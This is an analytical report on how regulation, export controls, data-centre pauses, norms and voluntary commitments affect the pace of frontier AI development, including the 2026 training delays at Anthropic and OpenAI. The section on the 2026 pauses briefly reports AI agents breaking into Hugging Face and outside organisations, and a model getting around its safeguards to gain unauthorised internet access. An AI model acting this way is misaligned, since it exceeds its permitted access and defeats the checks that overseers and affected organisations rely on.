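*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%. Later use of the apps launched after the GDPR fell by nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would have found users. The direction of development also shifted. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, dropped from about 50% to 44%,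 although part of this drop continued an earlier trend.

The study has no control group, a weakness its authors acknowledge. The GDPR applies to anyone who handles Europeans' data, so they could not find apps that it did not affect. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of those by developers in six countries outside the EU. Either the law had a worldwide effect or something else caused the apps to disappear.

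A 2022 response by University of Oxford researchers suggests another possible cause. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and then carried out the first large purge of outdated apps in its store's ten-year history. Apple, which had always cleared out old apps, saw no similar collapse. This is a strong objection to the figure for exits, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store. A change at Google is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but this doesn't rule out a slowdown across the whole app market.

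*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared funding deals for EU and American start-ups from January 2014 to April 2019. According to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), monthly EU deals fell by 26% relative to American ones after the regulation took effect. The fall was 31% for start-ups that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The effect was largest in the first six months and only partly lasted through the next six.

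*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, the follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), suggests that much of the fall came from American investors. They led 21% fewer deals in the EU, while the 13% fall in deals led by EU investors was not statistically significant. Americans still took part in European deals, but more often as junior partners to a local investor who could judge the legal risk.

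A comparison between two regions can exaggerate the loss to the world. Suppose Europe and the United States each start with 100 deals, and ten move from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals to the United States' 110, a relative fall of 18%, although the total hasn't changed. The studies are therefore better evidence about where investors put their money than about how much innovation takes place.

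Little of this applies directly to a few very large developers. The GDPR hurt young firms most because compliance costs are largely fixed and their investors could easily go elsewhere. Such a rule may even strengthen the leaders. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites dropped 15% of their outside technology suppliers within a week of the GDPR taking effect. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

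### Chip export controls since 2022

Export controls come closer to an experiment on the effect of compute. The US government restricted sales of the best AI chips to Chinese developers but left their American rivals free to buy them. But the controls have changed so often that no single date separates the period before them from the period after.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington requires licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the tools to make them. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, whose slower links between chips keep them just inside the limits. |
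| October 2023 | New limits based on processing power stop sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the much weaker H20. |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory. |
| January–May 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce it. |
| April–August 2025 | The government blocks the H20, then allows it again in return for 15% of the revenue. |
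| December 2025–January 2026 | The government allows sales of the H200, with case-by-case review and a 25% payment. |
| May 2026 | Officials confirm that the controls cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote access to chips in other countries. |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, so allowing its sale to China loosened export controls considerably. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees those controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

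The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, by contrast tightens export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

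The limit is low by the standards of frontier AI. It equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of similar processing power. Officials will review license applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so enforcement will depend on how they decide them.

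### How Chinese developers responded

Chinese companies bought chips before each rule took effect. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had acquired about 10,000 A100s by the time the first controls began. In August 2023, two months before the rules tightened, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Such stockpiles delay a control's effect by a year or more, so an early comparison would show no effect.

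Smugglers have also brought chips into China, though how many is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver over a million H20s legally that year. An H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. If most of the smuggled chips were comparable to H100s, smuggling provided about as much training power as legal sales.

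More recent cases suggest that large shipments continued. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports that prosecutors and officials have been examining the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers made by Super Micro Computer. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300, one generation newer than the H200, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

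Chinese companies could also get access to chips in ways that may have been legal. They could rent chips in other countries, which the November rule now restricts. Their foreign subsidiaries may also have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for up to 18 months before the May 2026 clarification. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials dispute whether this gap ever existed.

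China's production of AI chips has grown more slowly than demand. The controls keep its largest chipmaker, SMIC, from buying the most advanced manufacturing tools, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. But the controls have also given Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. China's government has added to Huawei's advantage by telling Chinese companies to stop buying some of the weaker chips that Washington still allowed.

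The overall gap in compute between the United States and China remained large. Epoch AI's survey of known AI supercomputers in 2025 found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. The survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive, so China's true share may have been higher. The survey also predates the sale of H200s to China.

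### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. V3 performed about as well as the best openly available American models. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a few months earlier. DeepSeek estimated the cost of the run at $5.6 million. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value.

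Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. DeepSeek's technical report gives the second claim some support. The H800's weak point was slow communication between chips, and the engineers set aside some of each chip's processing units to manage it. They also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision than was usual. A company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to set aside processing units for communication.

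Supporters of the controls interpret the same facts differently. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally because the first rule had a gap, so the model is weak evidence of what a tight rule would have done. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in training costs. He competes with DeepSeek and favours strict controls, but DeepSeek's own statements also support this interpretation. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In its report on V3.2 a year later, the company acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it.

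The second reading fits the evidence better, though the evidence doesn't show that the effect was large. V3's biggest saving came from using only a small part of the model for each piece of text, a design that American researchers had published years earlier, when they had no shortage of chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers could use them with far larger budgets. Shared methods help both sides move faster, but the side with less compute is still at a disadvantage.

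Whitfill and colleagues estimate that METR's time horizon rises with compute to the power 0.45, which gives a rough idea of how large that disadvantage should be. A developer with a tenth of the training compute and the same methods would have a horizon 2.8 times shorter, or one and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that developer would be six months behind.

This is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, but the agreement doesn't prove that the controls caused the lag. Chinese developers were behind before October 2022, and they would have had less money than their American rivals even without controls. The gap hasn't clearly widened since then, but that doesn't show that the controls failed, since it might otherwise have closed. Comparing Chinese and American developers also has the same flaw as comparing European and American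 start-ups. While chips are scarce, those that Nvidia can't sell to China go to other customers, so the controls may speed up the American developers used as the comparison group.

### European launches and the AI Act

Several companies have launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere, or not at all.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
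| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU users | – | "Unpredictable" regulation, according to Meta |

None of these delays resulted from a duty under the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. The companies also had reason to blame regulation, because they were lobbying against it. The most informative case is Bard, which Google launched in Britain in March 2023, when British data protection law was still nearly identical to the EU's. Bard's delay in the EU therefore came less from the text of the law than from the Irish regulator, which told Google that the company had not yet provided enough information.

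A rule that delays a European launch can slow research only indirectly, by reducing the money available for it. Google had already trained the model behind Bard, and its researchers went on to the next one while the company negotiated. Suppose Europe provides 20% of a developer's revenue, and each product sells for a year but reaches Europe three months late. The developer loses a quarter of its European sales, or 5% of its total revenue. If its compute spending normally grows fourfold a year, a 5% smaller budget puts it about two weeks behind.

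Limits on training data could have a more direct effect. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused its plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and it didn't begin that training until May 2025. Meta kept releasing models in the meantime, so the missing posts probably affected how well the models handled European languages and culture more than their overall capability.

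The AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't require developers to get a licence before training a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that details these duties, but Meta refused. The European Commission could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so too little time has passed to measure any effect.

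### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

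Neither law makes a developer wait for approval, so they directly cause little delay. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, about 0.01% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. Most leading developers had published safety plans before the law required them to. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models and letting the state sue over serious harm.

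The effect of these laws will be hard to measure. In principle, a researcher could use the French study's method and compare developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue, but only a handful of developers are near that line, and almost all frontier developers are above it. The laws could still change the direction of work, for example if a company tests for a danger because it has to publish the result, but there is no good evidence yet that they have.

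### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. Because the ban was sudden and covered a single country, it is an unusually clean natural experiment.

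Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing the daily output of over 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After the ban, experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code, perhaps because they had been spending time on ChatGPT's poor suggestions. Some Italians got around the ban through foreign connections, so the true effect of losing ChatGPT was probably larger in both groups.

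The experiment measures what happens when people can't use a finished model. It doesn't measure the effect on development, because OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco kept their tools and compute throughout. A ban on using AI inside the companies that build it would affect development, because so much of their research now depends on it. Italy's order did influence the product's direction, since OpenAI offered the new privacy settings to users everywhere.

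### The Texas pauses

Rules on land and electricity affect compute before anyone installs a chip. The largest recent case is in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August 2026 of data centres waiting to connect to the state's main grid. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first group study of large power users and final approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

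The second pause, on permits, lasted eight weeks. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, and one of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. The first pause, on grid connections, was still in place at the end of November. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* notes that a widely shared story missed this difference, and that a permit to build is of little use without a grid connection. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the commissioners who oversee it plan to discuss them a week later, so the grid pause will have lasted at least four months.

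The amount of capacity affected is much smaller than the headlines suggested. In August the queue contained over 1,800 requests totaling 474 gigawatts, five times the Texas grid's record demand. Many were speculative or duplicates of requests elsewhere. When ERCOT sorted them in September, it put 204 projects with 66 gigawatts in its top tier and another 158 with 128 gigawatts in the second. It excluded 373 projects with 302 gigawatts from the study. Even the top tier will probably shrink, since developers must now pay for their own grid connections and commit to minimum bills.

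A pause in grid studies delays data centres that would have opened one to several years after it, but doesn't affect those already running. Suppose Texas would have hosted 15% of the world's new AI capacity, and all of it arrives five months late. With world capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, the total at any time would be about 5% lower, which is less than three weeks of growth. The delay would be shorter if companies moved some projects to other states or worked faster once the pause ended. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy experts doubted from the start that the audit would do much to curb growth.

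### Local opposition and proposed moratoria

A longer pause may follow. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until the legislature passes stricter rules. Residents have objected to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and some legislators want to end the industry's tax breaks.

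Local opposition had already stopped or delayed projects elsewhere. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion. These totals measure planned spending and don't show how much compute was lost, because a company that fails in one county often builds in another.

Singapore's government approved almost no new data centres between 2019 and 2022, mainly to save land and electricity. Developers built across the border instead, in the Malaysian state of Johor, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing locations for data centres. The moratorium changed where companies built much more than how much they built. Since November 2026, however, American chips have needed a licence for export to Malaysia, so moving there would be harder today. Rules that each have a modest effect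 can have a larger one together if the second makes it harder to avoid the first.

A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026. If the United States would otherwise have hosted three quarters of new capacity, and no projects moved abroad, a complete one-year stop would leave the world total 45% lower than expected, or about eight months behind. The effect would arrive late, because a ban on new construction would normally let projects already under way finish, and these account for most of the capacity due in the next year or two.

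### Estimated effects compared

The figures for European launches and Texas combine observed delays with the illustrative assumptions above.

| Rule | Outcome measured | Estimated effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| French rules at 50 employees | Patents | No response to new demand just below the threshold; 5.7% less innovation overall | Strong near the threshold, moderate for the total |
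| GDPR | New apps | 47% fewer on Google's store | Moderate to weak; no control group |
| GDPR | EU start-up deals compared with US ones | 26% fewer | Fairly strong for location, weak for total investment |
| US chip export controls | China's lag behind the US frontier | Not isolated; a tenfold compute shortage would explain about six months | Weak |
| European data and competition law | Date of EU launch | 4 to 18 months later | Moderate |
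| European data and competition law | Pace of development | About two weeks if launches are three months late | Weak; a calculation |
| EU AI Act, California and New York laws | Pace of development | Not yet measured | None |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Programmers' output | Lower on routine tasks for experienced users, briefly higher for beginners | Strong for use, none for development |
| Texas pauses | Approvals | Eight weeks for permits, at least four months for the grid | Strong |
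| Texas pauses | World AI capacity | Less than three weeks' growth | Weak; a calculation |

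## Ethical norms, voluntary commitments and deliberate delay

Existing laws have barely delayed research at frontier developers, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training. A company may do this because its leaders think it is right, because employees or the public would object if it didn't, or because it expects its rivals to do the same. There is a separate model for each of these reasons.

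### Norms as a cost

A developer that breaks a norm may pay for it in conscience, and in reputation if anyone finds out. Gan's race model gives an idea of how large this cost would have to be. In that model, a company stops speeding up when the danger to itself equals the gain from finishing a month earlier. Suppose that breaking the norm also feels like losing a share *m* of the company's expected value for each month gained. The balance becomes

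V/N + m = r + k(N − 1)p/N.

With Gan's numbers for three companies, the racing threshold falls from 8.25% a month to 8.25% − 3*m*. If *m* is 1%, the companies accept another month of delay when it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 5.25%. The value of *m* would have to be about 2.7% to lower the threshold to 0.25%, the level that is best for the companies as a group. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion in late November. At that value, an *m* of 2.7% would require its leaders to mind gaining a month as much as losing $35 billion, and their rivals would have to feel the same way.

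The damage to a company's reputation also depends on what outsiders can see. They can see when the company releases a model, but not how much compute it uses for capability research. A norm enforced through reputation should therefore delay releases more than research.

### Staff who can leave

Because skilled researchers are scarce, they can help enforce a norm by leaving companies that break it. In the Greenblatt formula used earlier, research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, so a company that loses 10% of its research labour slows down by 5.6%, or about three weeks over a year. Losing 20% sets it back about six weeks. If the researchers join a rival, the company falls further behind.

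In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, so the protest mainly changed who did the work. Staff don't always push for caution. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Many of them owned shares whose value depended on the outcome.

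Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a quieter form of this pressure. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He counts this as part of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety to attract staff and customers. This is his account of his own company, and Zvi points out that candidates might praise a practice simply because they want the job.

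Employees who fear the technology may also decide to stay. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases from September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that tests whether safety methods fail, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but kept his job. A threat to resign is weaker when it comes from someone who hopes to make the work safer from inside. Staff will also lose leverage as AI takes over more of the research.

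### Restraint that spreads

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled behaviour that people adopt only after enough others have. Suppose one of five developers will hold back whatever the rest do, and the other four will hold back once one, two, three and four companies respectively have done so. Then all five hold back. But if the developer that needed one example needs two instead, nobody follows the first company. Two industries with almost the same attitudes can therefore behave very differently, so surveys of those attitudes would be a poor guide to which will slow down.

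Restraint can set off such a chain only if rivals can see it. A company that delays in secret, or can't prove that it has delayed, gives them little reason to delay too.

### When voluntary commitments work

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts studied commitments with evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In their 2020 model, *To Regulate or Not*, each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them and works *s* times as fast. Skipping them brings a probability *d* of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. With *s* at 1.5, *d* at 50% and a prize much larger than the other payoffs, a developer earns the following per period, as a share of what a careful developer would earn by winning alone:

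| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 0.50 | 0 |
| Developer skips them | 0.75 | 0.375 |

At these values, developers face a prisoner's dilemma like that of the two countries in the RAND model. In general, developers do better with mutual care when *d* is above 1 − 1/s, but it tends to spread by itself only when *d* is above 1 − 1/(3s). When *s* is 1.5, mutual care is therefore better but unlikely to spread by itself if the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers gain more on average by going fast, so penalizing everyone who skips precautions would slow work that is worthwhile in the model.

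In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), the same four researchers model developers who can choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely. Other developers or an institution punish those who sign and then break it. This arrangement produced good outcomes in all the short races they considered, because developers could commit when caution was more beneficial and decline to sign when speed was.

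A promise without a penalty leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged. Suppose instead that a developer caught breaking its promise forfeits the prize. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating on a careful rival earns 0.75 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 0.50 only if *q* is above one third. The agreement then needs inspectors who catch more than one in three violations and someone who will enforce the penalty.

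The model includes only the developers' gains and losses, which weakens the case for leaving low-risk work alone. If a disaster would mostly hurt other people, society may want precautions at levels of risk that developers would accept.

### Technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has collected cases of people not developing a technology despite strong incentives. Katja Grace's 2022 essay for the group, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists geoengineering, human cloning, genetic engineering of people and several kinds of medical research among these cases. One example is strep A vaccines, which American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

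The cases show that commercial or medical value doesn't make a technology inevitable. They can't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace looked for successes. Law was also responsible for much of the restraint in some of them, including the vaccine case.

The best-known voluntary pause in research came from biologists. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they better understood the danger. Seven months later, in February 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under suitable containment. The US National Institutes of Health made the meeting's recommendations a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years.

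Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries then banned reproductive cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Part of the reason is that cloning primates is difficult. Chinese researchers first cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly only in 2018, and just two babies survived from 79 implanted embryos. Fertility clinics can also offer most of their customers safer treatments. Also in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a related norm by editing the genes of human embryos, and outsiders learned of it only after twins had been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

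Three features help to show how far these cases apply to AI:

| Technology | Commercial value at the time | Who could proceed | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small | Dozens of laboratories, mostly with public grants | Fairly easy, since scientists published and funders could check |
| Human cloning | Small | Few teams with the skill, in many countries | Hard before a birth |
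| Solar geoengineering | Small for companies, possibly huge for society | Several states | Easy at full scale |
| Frontier AI | Anthropic alone earned $16 billion in half a year | Fewer than ten leading companies | Data centres are visible, but not what they compute |

Frontier AI has few developers, which makes restraint easier than it was for the biologists at Asilomar. But the technology's commercial value makes restraint much harder, and detecting violations is only partly possible. Asilomar is a better precedent for a short, narrow pause with a set review date than for an indefinite stop.

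### What AI companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models, protect model weights (the parameters that a thief would need to run a model) and label AI-generated content, among other things. Nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

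These scores understate compliance where a company did the work without publishing it, which is quite likely for security measures. They also don't measure restraint, since none of the promises required a company to slow down.

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped this commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic went from pausing regardless of what others did to pausing only under favourable conditions.

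A new call for restraint came in June, when Anthropic urged the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that this was within days of the company filing confidentially for its stock-market listing. According to Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog that is very critical of the company, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did too. Under that condition, a single refusal would leave Anthropic free to continue at its current pace.

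Employees then organised across companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 1,134 of them signed the letter that led the AI Futures Project to propose its four rules. They addressed it to the US government and did not ask their own employers to slow down. The AI Daily Brief lists reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Endorsing it was easy because it committed neither company to anything, but the letter showed their leaders that support for pacing was widespread among staff.

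In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but does not limit the speed of development. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it lacks the penalty that makes commitments work in Han and colleagues' model.

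Companies have taken some action on the promise of outside evaluators. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the evaluators inside Anthropic. But Zvi writes that companies have not shown evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

### The pauses of 2026 before November

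Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to the release of Mythos. Amodei, quoted by Tech Trenches, said the company held the model back from February to June and probably lost a large part of a lead of several months. It was worried that people would use the model for hacking. Mythos was also unusually expensive to use, so Anthropic, which was short of compute, gave up less revenue by restricting it. Shortly after the wider release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. That interruption is not evidence about norms because it was legally required.

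OpenAI has paused or delayed training after security failures. In July it found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September another model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models.

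OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September over safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Epoch's researchers have since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so the resulting gap in OpenAI's product line probably lasted no more than about two months.

Other companies reported delays in less detail. In August, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after finding that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

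### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Amodei's second essay on pacing described several delays. The largest affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

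Anthropic also paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and limited its own employees' use of one model. Johnson says the six weeks applied to the release, but in the essay they apply to pretraining. The difference matters because a company can postpone a release without slowing its research.

During the delay, Anthropic is moving people to safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have already moved and more than 100 others will follow. The company is also training sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay.

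Another measure targets the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security work are exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models and to let a qualified agency extend that wait.

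The cost of waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one it replaces, because the company can keep using the old one. If the new model makes research 10% faster, 14 days without it costs 14 × (1 − 1/1.1), or 1.3 days:

| Wait | Days lost if the new model makes research 10% faster | Days lost if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.3 | 7 |
| 60 days | 5.5 | 30 |
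| 90 days | 8.2 | 45 |

A 14-day wait therefore causes little delay today, and the company may spend part of it testing the model anyway. Like the AI Futures Project's nine-month limit, the legal version would delay progress much more once each new model greatly sped up research.

### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It also decides which work counts as safety and which as capability, but it did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or record which research used the new model.

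The objection is sound, but the delay has some independent support. The same blog reports that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, to protect its weights from theft. A company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The prospectus also listed the delay among the risks to investors, where it would have earned the company little praise.

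Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a checkable commitment would contain a named person who decides, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. Anthropic gave months rather than exact days and set no measurable standard for resuming. The evaluators already in its offices could confirm the start date and check the computing logs for compliance with the 14-day rule. Rivals could then see that the delay had happened, which would make it more useful as an example.

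### The share price that day

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. This doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes the next day, and the many funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen about 11% the previous Friday. Large swings were also normal for the new stock. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that it ranged from about $74 to $123 in little more than a week.

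If the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, investors had also known about it for five weeks. The rise is weak evidence even that they expected the delay to cost little.

### OpenAI's reply

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability level, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with evidence that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

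OpenAI wants to measure the levels partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. The figure depends on the test text and on how the developer divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that this makes companies' figures hard to compare. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning or from thinking longer. Since language models already predict text better than people do, it can't directly show how far a model exceeds human intelligence.

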